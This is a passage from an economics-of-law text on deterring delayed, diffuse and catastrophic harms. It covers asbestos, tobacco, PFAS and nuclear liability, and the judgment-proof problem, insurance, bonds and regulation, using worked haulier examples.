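Greenhouse gases raise in some ways the same problem as DES, on a larger scale. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and no one can trace a particular heatwave to a particular emitter. Each emitter's share of emissions, calculated from emissions records, can take the place of a DES manufacturer's market share.

In 2025 Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin published a method that they say can connect a single fossil fuel company to economic losses from extreme heat. They simulate the climate with and without the company's emissions, work out how much hotter the emissions made the hottest days in each region, and convert the extra heat into lost income using the past relation between heat and economic growth. The physical steps are better established than the economic one, which depends on how well past statistics separate heat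 from other influences on growth. The comparison also assumes that the company's oil and gas would otherwise have stayed in the ground. If the company hadn't sold them, a competitor might have sold more, and a court would have to decide whether to take that possibility into account.

The best-known lawsuit ended before the court had to weigh this kind of evidence. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house lies below a swollen glacial lake, asked the German energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of flood protection, in line with its share of the world's emissions. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law for the effects of climate change, but it dismissed his claim because it found the danger to his house too small. It therefore did not have to decide how much of the danger RWE had caused.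 The claim was also for protection against a future flood, so even a victory would not have made RWE pay for past harm.

### When is the estimate good enough?

For the plant, the pills and the oil company, the size of the sanction depends on what would have happened if the defendant had not acted, which nobody can observe. When the harm is a common disease, estimating this requires a statistical model, and the evaluator has to use judgment to choose one.

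An error in such a model's background rate may skew thousands of claims in the same direction, so it does not cancel out as random errors in damages can. A court should therefore want evidence that the model makes correct predictions where they can be checked. A model of the plant's cancers should predict the number of cases in regions without a plant, and the fall in cases, after a suitable delay, when a plant closes. Its result should also hold under other reasonable assumptions. If one defensible estimate of the background rate attributes 40 cases to the plant and another attributes none, the model cannot justify charging the plant for 40.

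How precise the estimate of causation needs to be depends on the liability rule. Under proportional liability, a rough estimate is good enough if it is unbiased, because the plant still saves about the right amount by preventing a case. Under the threshold rule, a rough estimate is also good enough if it is far from 50 percent, but near 50 percent a few cases either way decide whether the plant pays 22 million or nothing. The sales-based shares for DES were usable once the parties had compiled national figures. For climate damage, shares of emissions are more reliable than the sums of money that economists attach to them.

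## What happens when harm appears decades later?

Some daughters of women who took DES developed cancer ten years or more after being exposed in the womb, and diseases caused by asbestos usually take 20 to 40 years to appear. A long latency (the time between an exposure or act and the appearance of harm) makes causes harder to prove. It also weakens deterrence even when the cause is certain, because a firm choosing its precautions gives little weight to a payment that is decades away and may never come due.

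### Why a distant penalty deters less

A sum due in the future is worth less than the same sum today, because money in hand can earn a return. At a discount rate of r a year, a harm of h that appears in T years has a present value of

h/(1 + r)^T.

Suppose the haulier carries a chemical, and an accident today causes 100,000 of harm 30 years later. If society uses a discount rate of 2 percent, that harm is worth about 55,000 now. A firm whose investors expect a return of 8 percent values a future bill for the harm at about 10,000, or about 5,000 if it has an even chance of surviving long enough to pay.

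As before, care costs 100 a trip and cuts the probability of an accident from 0.4 to 0.2 percent. The table gives the present value of the harm that care prevents, assuming the firm is equally likely to fail in any year.

| Years until the harm appears | Saving to society | Saving to the firm | Cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 164 | 74 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 27 | 100 |
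| 30 | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 40 | 91 | 4 | 100 |

The haulier drops the precaution once the delay exceeds about seven years, although the precaution stays worthwhile for society up to about 35 years. Many people would object to the last row because it gives less weight to a death merely because it comes later. A lower social discount rate would further widen the gap between society and the firm. But investors may demand 8 percent partly because the firm could fail, in which case the calculation counts that risk twice. Without the separate allowance for failure, the firm's saving at 30 years is 20, still far below the cost of care.

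In theory, courts could correct for the delay with a larger penalty, as they could for undetected harm. With a 30-year delay, the haulier would have to owe about 1.1 million, eleven times the harm, but half the time the haulier would no longer exist to pay it.

Managers have even less reason than the firm to guard against harm that appears decades later. A manager who expects to leave in five years and whose bonus depends on annual profit gains by skipping the precaution and will be gone when the claims arrive. A fall in the share price could hurt the manager sooner, but only if investors learn of the danger, which gives managers a reason to keep quiet about it.

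Evidence also decays. Witnesses die, and nobody remembers which products a building site used in 1955. Legal time limits can block claims too. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a study by the American research organisation RAND, reports that many state courts at first counted the time limit from when the worker first breathed the dust, so it ran out long before the worker fell ill. Most states now count it from when the worker discovers the injury. That change created a new problem, because the traditional rule allows only one lawsuit per wrong. A worker who sued over harmless scarring around the lungs could not sue again after developing cancer. Many states have since allowed a second claim.

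### Asbestos

Builders and manufacturers once used asbestos, a cheap, heat-resistant mineral, in products ranging from ships to hair dryers. Doctors recognised in the 1920s that breathing its fibres caused disease, according to the economist Michelle White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*. Around the same time, American and Canadian companies stopped selling life insurance to asbestos workers, because they would have had to pay when the workers died. The manufacturers had much less to fear. In the 1930s the major producers commissioned research that confirmed the danger, then kept the results secret. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, medically examined its workers but did not tell them if they had asbestosis, a potentially fatal scarring of the lungs. American consumption grew from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to 700,000 tonnes in 1951.

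For most of that period, liability gave the producers little reason to change. Workers' compensation barred employees from suing their employers, and many workers got nothing from it because they had left the job or missed the deadline. Shipyard and construction workers who handled asbestos products could sue the manufacturers, but they had to prove negligence. As late as 1969, Johns-Manville paid just under $1 million in compensation to 285 employees with severe asbestosis, or about $3,500 each.

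By 1973, there was strong evidence that asbestos was killing insulation workers. One study followed 370 of them who had belonged to a union in 1942. Between 1963 and 1968, 113 of them died, when normal death rates would have led to about 60 deaths. In 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable to an insulation worker. Another 25,000 lawsuits followed over the next decade, and plaintiffs' lawyers uncovered proof of what the producers had known.

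American asbestos consumption peaked at 750,000 tonnes in 1974 and had fallen to about 25,000 by 1994. White thinks liability contributed more to this decline than regulation did. The federal workplace limit for 1976 still allowed a worker to breathe 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day, and a court overturned a proposed ban in 1991. In Europe, where victims found it much harder to sue, consumption fell more slowly until governments began to ban asbestos in the 1990s. This evidence is suggestive, but *Borel*, the first federal limits and the new medical studies all came within about ten years, so their effects are hard to separate. White draws no conclusion from the early 1970s for that reason.

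If liability did drive asbestos off the American market, it did so about 40 years after producers learned of the danger. The threat of lawsuits had a small effect before *Borel*, leading producers to begin putting mild warnings on insulation in 1964. Most of the people who fell ill had already been exposed. RAND cites a forecast that between 2005 and 2049 about 89,000 Americans would develop mesothelioma, a deadly cancer whose only established cause is asbestos.

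### The Manville trust and the bankruptcies that followed

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. The judge observed that the company could pay its existing debts and that its real concern was future claims. Under the plan the court confirmed in 1988, a trust took over the claims. It received four fifths of the company's shares, along with bonds, cash and insurance money, for a total of about $3.15 billion according to RAND. The planners expected 50,000 to 100,000 future claims and meant to pay them all in full.

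Within two years the trust was running out of money, and a judge halted most payments. The trust resumed paying in 1995 at 10 percent of each claim's value, then cut the rate to 5 percent in 2001 after consultants predicted at least 1.5 million more claims. A worker with a $100,000 claim would therefore have received the full amount in 1989, while a coworker from the same site with the same disease and an equal claim would have received only $5,000 in the second half of 2001.

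By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims, and businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on them, according to *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), a summary of the RAND study. Of each dollar, 42 cents went to claimants, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to plaintiffs' lawyers and related costs. By mid-2004, at least 73 companies facing large numbers of claims had filed for bankruptcy.

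Each bankruptcy increased the burden on the remaining companies, because under joint and several liability a solvent defendant can owe a bankrupt one's share. Lawyers also looked for new defendants. They sued the baby food company Gerber, for example, because its factories contained asbestos. RAND points out that such lawsuits undermine deterrence, since executives have no reason to change their behaviour if they think it has little to do with their liability. The bankruptcies also eliminated about 60,000 jobs, according to an estimate by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues that RAND cites. Few of the employees who lost those jobs can have been among the people who hid the research in the 1930s.

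Unlike ordinary lawsuits, bankruptcy can settle the claims of people who are not yet ill. Asbestos companies also tried to do this through class action settlements, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected two of them, in 1997 and 1999. In an asbestos bankruptcy, 75 percent of current claimants must approve the plan, while future claimants have no vote. White argues that this rule overpays current claimants at the expense of later ones, and that it overpays people without any disability, who can outvote the seriously ill and have reason to accept a low payment. Courts do appoint a representative for future claimants, but the Manville trust's record suggests that it is hard to reserve enough money for them.

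### Tobacco

Cigarette makers avoided paying for even longer. Large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and smokers began to sue in 1954. Over the next four decades, smokers and their families filed about 800 claims without collecting any damages. In 1988, a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The companies spent heavily to fight every case, and few plaintiffs could afford to keep going.

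From the mid-1960s, the companies could also point to the warnings that Congress required on cigarette packets. Juries generally thought these warnings sufficient and concluded that people who smoked anyway had accepted the risk, so the manufacturers did not have to compensate them.

In 1994 state governments began to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' best defence had been that smokers chose to smoke, which did not apply to a state. Four states settled separately, and in November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Together, the settlements required the industry to pay $246 billion over 25 years. The agreement also banned cigarette billboards and cartoon characters in advertising.

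The yearly payments under the agreement rise and fall with current cigarette sales, not with the harm a company did in the past. The main companies passed the cost on almost at once by raising wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet. The settlement therefore works much like a cigarette tax. It probably prevented some harm, because higher prices lead people to smoke less, but smokers in 1999 and later paid for it, not the shareholders who had profited from sales in the 1950s. The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in continued smoking.

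Smoking had been in decline for decades before the settlement, as people learned of the danger and governments raised taxes and restricted where people could smoke. Liability explains little of that earlier decline, since the industry had not yet paid anything. Its main contributions came late, through higher prices, limits on advertising, and the release of internal documents that revealed what the companies had known.

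### Moving the hazard to a company with nothing to lose

A long delay gives a firm time to separate its assets from its liabilities. Suppose a manufacturer worth 50 million hands its most dangerous process to a contractor worth 200,000. If workers fall ill 30 years later, the only company they can sue may have closed, or may never have had enough money to pay them. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) argues that large, delayed damages give firms an incentive to make this kind of arrangement. Firms have more to gain from evading large damages, and the delay gives them many ways to do it.

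Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea with data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for hidden hazards expanded. According to a later summary, they linked the change in liability rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that divestiture may be a significant problem. But federal workplace safety rules arrived in the same years, and small firms may have found those easier to escape too. A count of new firms also doesn't show whether more workers were hurt.

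*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different hazardous waste laws. After allowing for the possibility that pollution itself influences which liability rules states adopt, it finds that strict liability reduced the number and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown. Evasion by small firms may therefore reduce the benefits of liability without eliminating them. However, a toxic spill is usually visible within days, so these results are weaker evidence about diseases that take 30 years to appear.

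### Talc, PFAS and glyphosate

Johnson & Johnson tried a more direct way of separating assets from claims. Tens of thousands of people said that asbestos in its talc-based baby powder had given them cancer, which the company denied. In October 2021 it used a Texas law to divide a subsidiary in two, assigned the talc claims to one half, and put that half into bankruptcy while the rest of the group operated normally. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because the new company, which Johnson & Johnson had promised up to about $60 billion in funding, was not in financial distress. A second attempt failed that summer for similar reasons. In March 2025 a Texas judge rejected a third, worth about $9 billion, partly because of problems with how lawyers had collected claimants' votes, and the company said it would return to fighting the claims in court.

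The manufacturer in Ringleb and Wiggins's paper wanted to leave its victims with a shell company that had no assets. Johnson & Johnson instead offered billions to cap the total it would pay and to settle future claims as well. It replaced talc with cornstarch in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, after selling talc powder for more than a century.

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that hardly break down in the environment and are used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. After discussions with federal regulators, the chemical company 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making one of the most worrying of them. In 2015 DuPont moved its PFAS business, with many of the associated liabilities, into a new company called Chemours. Chemours sued in 2019, claiming that DuPont had greatly understated their cost, and the companies later agreed to share the liabilities.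 In June 2023, more than two decades after 3M's announcement, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over 13 years, and DuPont, Chemours and a related company agreed to pay them $1.185 billion.

These settlements avoided part of the delay because the water suppliers did not have to wait for anybody to fall ill. They sought the cost of testing and filtering water, which they could measure as soon as they found the chemicals. Counting a harm that appears earlier can thus shorten the delay by decades. Even so, the settlements came more than half a century after production started.

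John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about two decades and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. He sued the manufacturer, Monsanto, in 2019, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had not warned of a cancer risk. On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two. The majority held that federal law bars such claims when the Environmental Protection Agency has approved a pesticide's label without requiring a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). In her dissent, Justice Jackson said the decision left Durnell without a remedy for significant harm (KCUR, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup*, 2026).

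The justices did not decide whether glyphosate, Roundup's best-known ingredient, causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, and more than 100,000 legal cases followed, according to KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026). The EPA disagrees with the agency, and Reason's *Supreme Court Quashes Scientifically Bogus Lawsuits Against Roundup Herbicide* (2026) lists European, Canadian and Australian regulators that have also found glyphosate safe when used as directed.

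If the regulators are right, the ruling spares a harmless product the kind of liability costs that mistaken verdicts imposed on Bendectin. If they are wrong, Monsanto will escape many claims for real harm because the EPA approved its label in advance. Either way, the EPA's judgment now counts for more than a jury's finding of harm in these cases. The law firm Dechert reads the decision as extending to other products regulated under similar laws, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

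In 2021 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto in 2018, announced that it would replace glyphosate in its weedkillers for American home gardeners. It said it was doing so to reduce the risk of further lawsuits, not because of safety concerns. Liability can therefore change a firm's conduct even when nobody has established that the change prevents harm.

### Making firms pay sooner

One response to delayed harm is to hold firms liable for what they did before the law existed. The federal Superfund law of 1980 holds current owners of a contaminated site strictly liable for cleaning it up, along with many past owners and companies that sent waste there. The law came too late to deter dumping in 1950, but it can affect current decisions because a buyer who may have to pay for the cleanup will inspect the land first. If the buyer expects a cleanup to cost $100,000 in 20 years and discounts at 8 percent,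 the site is worth about $21,000 less today, and its present owner bears that loss.

Firms may also learn from retroactive laws that a practice can become costly even if it is legal now. But a firm can take precautions only if it suspects a particular danger, and it may have no idea which of its chemicals will turn out to be harmful. Many people also think it unfair to charge a firm for conduct that was lawful at the time.

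Deferred pay is aimed at managers who will leave before the harm appears. A company can hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the manager's decisions turn out badly. British regulators required banks to do this after the financial crisis, but in 2025 they cut the deferral period for the most senior bankers from eight years to four. Either period may be long enough to reveal bad loans, but not the harm from asbestos, and a manager is unlikely to accept a bonus that arrives after 30 years. Someone must also decide whether the manager was responsible for the bad result.

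Under medical monitoring, a firm pays for regular check-ups for people it has exposed to a hazard, before they become ill. Some American courts allow this and others do not. DuPont agreed to a version of it in a settlement with people whose drinking water contained a PFAS chemical from its plant in West Virginia. Nearly 70,000 residents took part in a health survey. Three epidemiologists acceptable to both sides examined the evidence and by 2012 had found probable links between the chemical and six diseases, including kidney cancer. DuPont then had to fund monitoring and could no longer dispute that the chemical can cause those diseases. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 claims.

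Monitoring brings some of the cost forward and preserves evidence that would otherwise disappear. But the payment is a poor measure of the harm because it depends on the price of the tests. Annual scans for an exposure that kills one person in ten may cost less than the tests for an exposure that hurts almost no one.

Liability for exposure goes further and charges the firm for the risk itself. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 workers to a dust that gives each a 10 percent chance of a disease in 30 years, and each case causes 100,000 of harm. The expected harm is 10 million, with a present value of about 5.5 million at a 2 percent discount rate. A charge of 5,500 per worker today would make the firm take that harm fully into account, whatever its own discount rate or chances of survival, and the managers who chose the exposure would bear the cost.

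If the money went straight to the workers, the 900 who stayed healthy would each receive 5,500 for a disease they never developed. The 100 who fell ill would receive the same sum, which would grow to 10,000 over 30 years at 2 percent, a tenth of their loss. Something similar happened in asbestos litigation. Some states let people recover damages for exposure or for fear of cancer, and Carroll and colleagues found that claims for conditions other than cancer came to make up 90 percent of new filings. Some evidence suggests that most of those claimants could still go about their daily lives normally. Paying them left less for people with fatal diseases.

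A better scheme would put the 5.5 million into a fund, where it would grow to 10 million and pay each of the 100 patients in full. The Manville trust was also meant to pay later victims in full, but it failed because its planners greatly underestimated the number of claims. The planners of an exposure fund would have to make a similar forecast decades earlier, before anyone had fallen ill. The charge would then depend on an evaluator's estimate of the risk, as an act-based fine does, and the firm would have a strong incentive to influence that estimate. In the 1930s, asbestos producers had some of the best evidence on the material and kept it secret.

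## Can liability deter harms too large to pay for?

A firm pays a charge for exposure while it still has money. Under ordinary liability, it pays after the harm, when it may owe more than everything it owns. Lawyers call injurers judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they may cause. Even injurers with substantial assets can be judgment-proof, since a nightclub fire can cost more than its owner is worth, and a drug with bad side effects can ruin even a large company.

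### A haulier with little to lose

Suppose the haulier owns only 20,000. An accident still does 100,000 of harm, but the haulier loses 20,000 at most. If y stands for its assets, its expected cost per trip under strict liability is no longer x + p(x)h but

x + p(x) × (y or h, whichever is smaller).

A careless trip costs it 80 in expected payments (0.4 percent of 20,000). A careful trip costs 140 (100 for care and 40 in expected payments). It therefore takes no care and makes every trip that is worth more than 80 to it, even though each trip causes 400 in expected harm.

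*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the same two distortions in an electricity company with $100 million in assets. Because the company can lose only that $100 million, it may build a nuclear power plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, and may then spend too little on the plant's safety.

He also found that the problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. The table shows the haulier's expected cost per trip at different levels of wealth.

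| What the haulier owns | Strict liability, careless | Strict liability, careful | Negligence, careless | Negligence, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80 | 140 | 80 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 120 | 160 | 120 | 100 |
| 60,000 | 240 | 220 | 240 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 300 | 400 | 100 |

Under negligence, the haulier takes care once it has assets of 25,000, because care frees it from liability. Under strict liability, care only halves its chance of having to pay, so it takes care only once it has 50,000. If its assets fall between those figures, negligence prevents more accidents per trip than strict liability. Strict liability also loses much of its advantage in encouraging precautions that courts can't see. A precaution that would save a solvent haulier 80 in expected damages saves a haulier with assets of 20,000 only 16.

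A larger penalty does not help, because the haulier cannot pay more than it owns. If victims trace one accident in four, a careless trip costs this haulier an average of 20, with or without a detection multiplier.

The haulier also has no reason to make accidents less severe. A stronger tank that cut the damage from 100,000 to 50,000 would save it nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it.

### When nobody is left to collect

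Even a very rich firm may escape paying if the harm is large enough, because the disaster could kill the people who would trace the harm and sue, or destroy the courts they would use. In the United States, damages for a death generally depend on the survivors' losses, so an accident that kills whole families also leaves fewer people with a claim.

Let s be the probability that claimants and a working court remain after a disaster. The firm's expected payment is s times the smaller of its assets and the harm. Suppose a firm worth 50 billion could cause either of two disasters. One does 10 billion of damage and leaves claimants and courts intact, so s is 1 and the firm expects to pay 10 billion. The other does 1,000 billion of damage and reduces s to 0.1, so the firm expects to pay 5 billion. The firm therefore expects to pay half as much for a disaster that does a hundred times the damage.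 If s is zero, it faces no legal sanction, whatever the law prescribes.

Fear for their own lives may still give the firm's owners some reason for care, but not enough, because they weigh only the risk to themselves. An owner who would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of death for a large enough profit would impose the same chance on everyone else, who would get none of the profit.

### How little a clean record shows

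A separate problem is that very large disasters are usually rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a firm is safe. Suppose one firm has a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance. Most firms of either kind will go 30 years without a disaster, since the probability of doing so is 0.99^30, or 74 percent, for the first and 0.999^30, or 97 percent, for the second.

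Suppose an inspector initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be of either kind. After 30 years without a disaster, the inspector should put the probability that it is the safer kind at 0.97/(0.97 + 0.74), or about 57 percent. Reaching 95 percent on the firm's record alone would take about 325 years without a disaster.

Competition can make matters worse in the meantime. If the riskier firms save money by skipping precautions, about three quarters of them will have lower costs and a spotless record after 30 years. Rivals may copy them and their managers may be promoted for efficiency, while the firms that took more care will look wasteful.

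Pooling the records of many firms helps if the firms are alike. A hundred firms observed for 30 years would have about 30 disasters at the higher risk and three at the lower one, and an insurer or regulator could easily tell the difference. But this requires waiting for several disasters, which is unacceptable if even one would be intolerable. Minor leaks and near misses happen sooner and more often. They are useful evidence if the failures that cause them could also cause the disaster, but an engineer has to judge whether they could.

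A sanction for a rare disaster can deter a firm only if the firm foresees the disaster. A haulier that dents a lorry every month learns from the repair bills, even if it never thinks ahead. A firm facing an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 will probably receive no bill during its managers' working lives. If they wrongly believe that the risk is one in a million, they will underestimate the threat of liability a thousandfold, and they are unlikely to learn of their mistake before a disaster happens.

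### Minimum assets and bonds

One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, which keeps out firms with too little to lose. If every haulier had to own at least 50,000 in assets, even the poorest would find it worthwhile to take care. But the rule would also exclude some hauliers whose trips are worth making. Even a careless trip benefits society if it is worth 500, because its expected harm is 400.

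Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay $100,000 to run it should be allowed to, but requiring $2 million in assets would shut out many such owners.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Firms that own almost as much as the harm already have nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does very little damage, and some of them bring substantial benefits. In his model, a minimum is worth having only if the activity's average benefit is less than the harm expected when people take no care. In the haulier's trade, the average trip would have to be worth less than 400. The model assumes that people's wealth is fixed. In practice, firms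 can raise capital to meet a requirement, which reduces the drawbacks of a higher minimum, and they can also hide assets from creditors.

A bond is a more targeted version of the same idea. Before it starts, the firm deposits money or pays a guarantor to promise it. If the firm fails to repair the harm it does, the state collects that money, so it doesn't have to seek payment from a bankrupt company.

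In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) used Texas administrative records to study the effects of tighter bonding rules for oil and gas producers, which made it harder to avoid clean-up costs by going bankrupt. He found that small producers' environmental performance improved substantially and that they produced less. The rules had little effect on the larger firms that produced most of the oil. The theory predicts this pattern if small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their losses. The study is less informative about disasters, because abandoned wells are common and the state has a fair idea of what it costs to plug one, while nobody has comparable experience for setting a bond for an accident that has never happened.

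### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover far more than a firm owns, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 insures against a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Without insurance, the haulier with 20,000 expects to pay 80 for a careless trip. Full cover would cost it 400 for that trip, or 200 for a careful one, so it will buy full cover only if the law requires it.

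Compulsory insurance solves the problem completely if the insurer can check the brakes and set the premium accordingly. The haulier again bears the full cost of each trip, so it takes care and makes the right number of trips, even though it has only 20,000 in assets.

If the insurer cannot observe care, a fully covered haulier has no reason to take any, and the premium will settle at 400. Requiring insurance still stops trips worth less than the harm they do, but it can make the driving worse. A haulier with 60,000 would take care without insurance, because a careful trip costs it 220 and a careless one 240. With full cover, it would stop taking care. For firms like this, banning liability insurance may work better than requiring it.

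Partial cover can also reduce care because the premium leaves the insured person with less to lose. Shavell considers a person with $200,000 who faces a possible liability of $1 million. If he pays a $30,000 premium for $500,000 of cover, an accident will still bankrupt him, but he will lose only his remaining $170,000.

When insurers cannot observe care, a minimum asset rule may therefore be better than compulsory insurance. In another of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 15 percent chance of causing harm of 100, which falls to 10 percent if people spend 2.49 on care. Half of them own 50 and half own 20. Care reduces the richer people's expected liability by 2.50, so they take it, but it reduces the poorer people's by only 1. A minimum asset requirement of 50 admits only the richer people, who will be careful. An insurance requirement low enough for the poorer people to meet would admit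 them too, and they would be careless. One high enough to exclude them would force the richer people to buy cover, and the premium would leave them with too little to lose for care to be worth 2.49. The result depends on the tiny gap between 2.49 and 2.50, so the example shows that an asset rule can be better, but not that it usually is.

Compulsory insurance also means that someone is again evaluating the haulier's conduct. The insurer inspects the haulier's brakes and sets a premium based on its judgment, which the haulier pays whether or not an accident follows. The insurer has a better reason than most inspectors to judge correctly, because it loses its own money if it is wrong. But this incentive extends only to losses the insurer can pay. An insurer with capital of one billion has no more reason to worry about losses above that amount than the haulier has to worry about losses beyond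 its own assets.

Rare disasters are also hard to price. For a disaster that would cause a billion in damage, the fair annual premium is 10 million if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and 1 million if it is 1 in 1,000. Thirty years without a disaster barely helps an insurer tell which risk is right, and the firm will tend to buy from whichever insurer believes the risk is lower. Proposals to require AI developers to carry insurance face the same difficulty.

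### Parent companies, contractors and lenders

The law can also make a richer party pay for harm that a poorer one causes. Employers are commonly liable for accidents their employees cause at work, and a legislature could make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by the contractor that runs its most dangerous process. The richer party may be able to reduce the risk. Shavell mentions an employer that trains its staff to handle hazardous waste or buys a double-walled tanker, and a lender that refuses to finance a dangerous project.

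Extended liability works best when the richer party can see how careful the poorer one is. A bank that cannot judge its borrowers' care will charge them all more to cover its own risk. The higher charge, like an insurance premium, leaves the borrower with less to lose. The richer party may also keep less capital in its own business to limit what victims can collect. Each additional defendant also makes litigation more expensive, so it would make little sense to hold a householder liable for an accident caused by a lorry delivering a sofa.

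In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested whether parent companies' liability affects their subsidiaries' pollution. In 1998 the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up that pollution. Courts in some parts of the country already gave parents this protection, so Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries affected by the decision with those that were not, before and after it. Toxic emissions rose at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, apparently because those plants invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more.

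This is fairly strong evidence that firms respond to who will pay, if emissions in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But it concerns routine pollution, which a parent company can monitor every year. A parent may find it much harder to tell whether a subsidiary has reduced a 1-in-1,000 risk.

### Rules that apply before the harm

The remaining option is to control the conduct directly. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares such regulation with liability, which firms can partly escape. The regulator knows the average risk but cannot tell which firms are more dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them.

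A variation on the haulier example shows the trade-off. Suppose half the lorries carry furniture and half carry chemicals. An accident causes 20,000 of harm if the lorry carries furniture and 180,000 if it carries chemicals. A brake check costs 100 and cuts the probability of an accident from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, so it prevents 40 of expected harm on a furniture trip and 360 on a chemical trip. Only the chemical lorries should have the check. If a regulator cannot tell the lorries apart, its best option is to require the check for all of them, wasting 60 on each furniture trip to gain 260 on each chemical trip.

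Strict liability does better than regulation if the hauliers have enough money. A chemical haulier with 60,000 checks its brakes because this saves it 120 in expected liability, more than the check costs. A furniture haulier does not check. But if each haulier has only 40,000, the check saves the chemical haulier just 80, less than it costs, so nobody checks. Regulation is then the better choice, even though it also makes furniture hauliers do checks that aren't worth the cost.

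Shavell proves a more general result for firms whose potential harm varies continuously. If firms own very little, or victims very rarely sue, regulation alone is best. If liability is weakened but still deters somewhat, using both is best, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. The most dangerous firms will take more care than the standard requires because they still fear lawsuits, so the regulator can require less of the others. In this model, a disaster that leaves nobody to sue has a zero chance of leading to a lawsuit, so only regulation can deter it.

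*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) argues that societies broadly follow this logic. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to tort law and regulate serious threats to health and the environment, where injurers are more likely to escape a lawsuit or to lack the money to pay.

Like negligence, regulation does not charge a firm for the harm it causes while obeying the rules, so the firm may do too much of the activity. A tax equal to the expected harm would correct this, and Shavell points out that a firm may be able to afford the tax even if it could never pay for the harm.

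These measures rely again on evaluators, whom harm-based sanctions were supposed to make less important. Somebody has to decide which precautions a firm must take, or estimate the probability of harm for setting a tax, before any harm has tested that judgment. When disasters are very rare, a regulator's mistake can go uncorrected for decades because both the regulator and the firm will appear to have good records until one happens.

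### Insuring nuclear power

The United States has combined several of these remedies for nuclear power since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act now requires the operator of each large reactor to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, all the operators owe a further premium, up to a fixed maximum for each reactor. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators can be required to give up the defence that they were careful, which makes their liability strict in effect. Total liability is capped at the sum of the private policy and the shared premiums. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any harm beyond that.

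The scheme makes far more money available than a single operator might have, but sharing the cost weakens the incentive to prevent an accident. If there are a hundred reactors, the operator of the damaged one pays only a hundredth of the shared premiums, though losing the reactor may worry it more. The other operators have a reason to monitor it, since they would help pay for its mistakes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, although fear of stricter regulation would have been reason enough. A federal regulator also licenses and inspects every reactor, so safety never depended on liability alone.

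Critics call the cap on liability a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the expected harm above it. Suppose the worst accident would do 110 billion of damage and the cap is 10 billion. If a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an accident each year, its operator avoids an expected annual cost of 10 million. If the chance is 1 in a million, the operator avoids only 100,000.

Defenders reply that without the Act, an operator worth 5 billion would go bankrupt and victims would get 5 billion instead of 10, so the Act makes the industry pay more after a large accident than ordinary company law would. The reply is right about a small operator standing alone, but it is less convincing for the reactor's manufacturer, which the cap also protects and which may have much more to lose. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, it accepted a lower court's finding that the power company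 in the case would probably not have been able to complete and run its plants without the Act, so the protection was evidently worth something to the industry. The cap is a subsidy compared with a rule that made firms pay for all the harm they do, but its size depends on the probability of a large accident, and such accidents are too rare for anyone to measure that probability from experience.

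## What goes wrong when people are paid by results?

Governments can use outcome-based contracts to pay training firms and hospitals for results, such as people finding jobs or leaving hospital, without judging how well each provider did its work. This is possible because these results are common, whereas nuclear accidents are too rare to show how safe a plant is. But payment depends on a record of the result, and people can often improve the record without improving the result.

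### Why pay for results at all?

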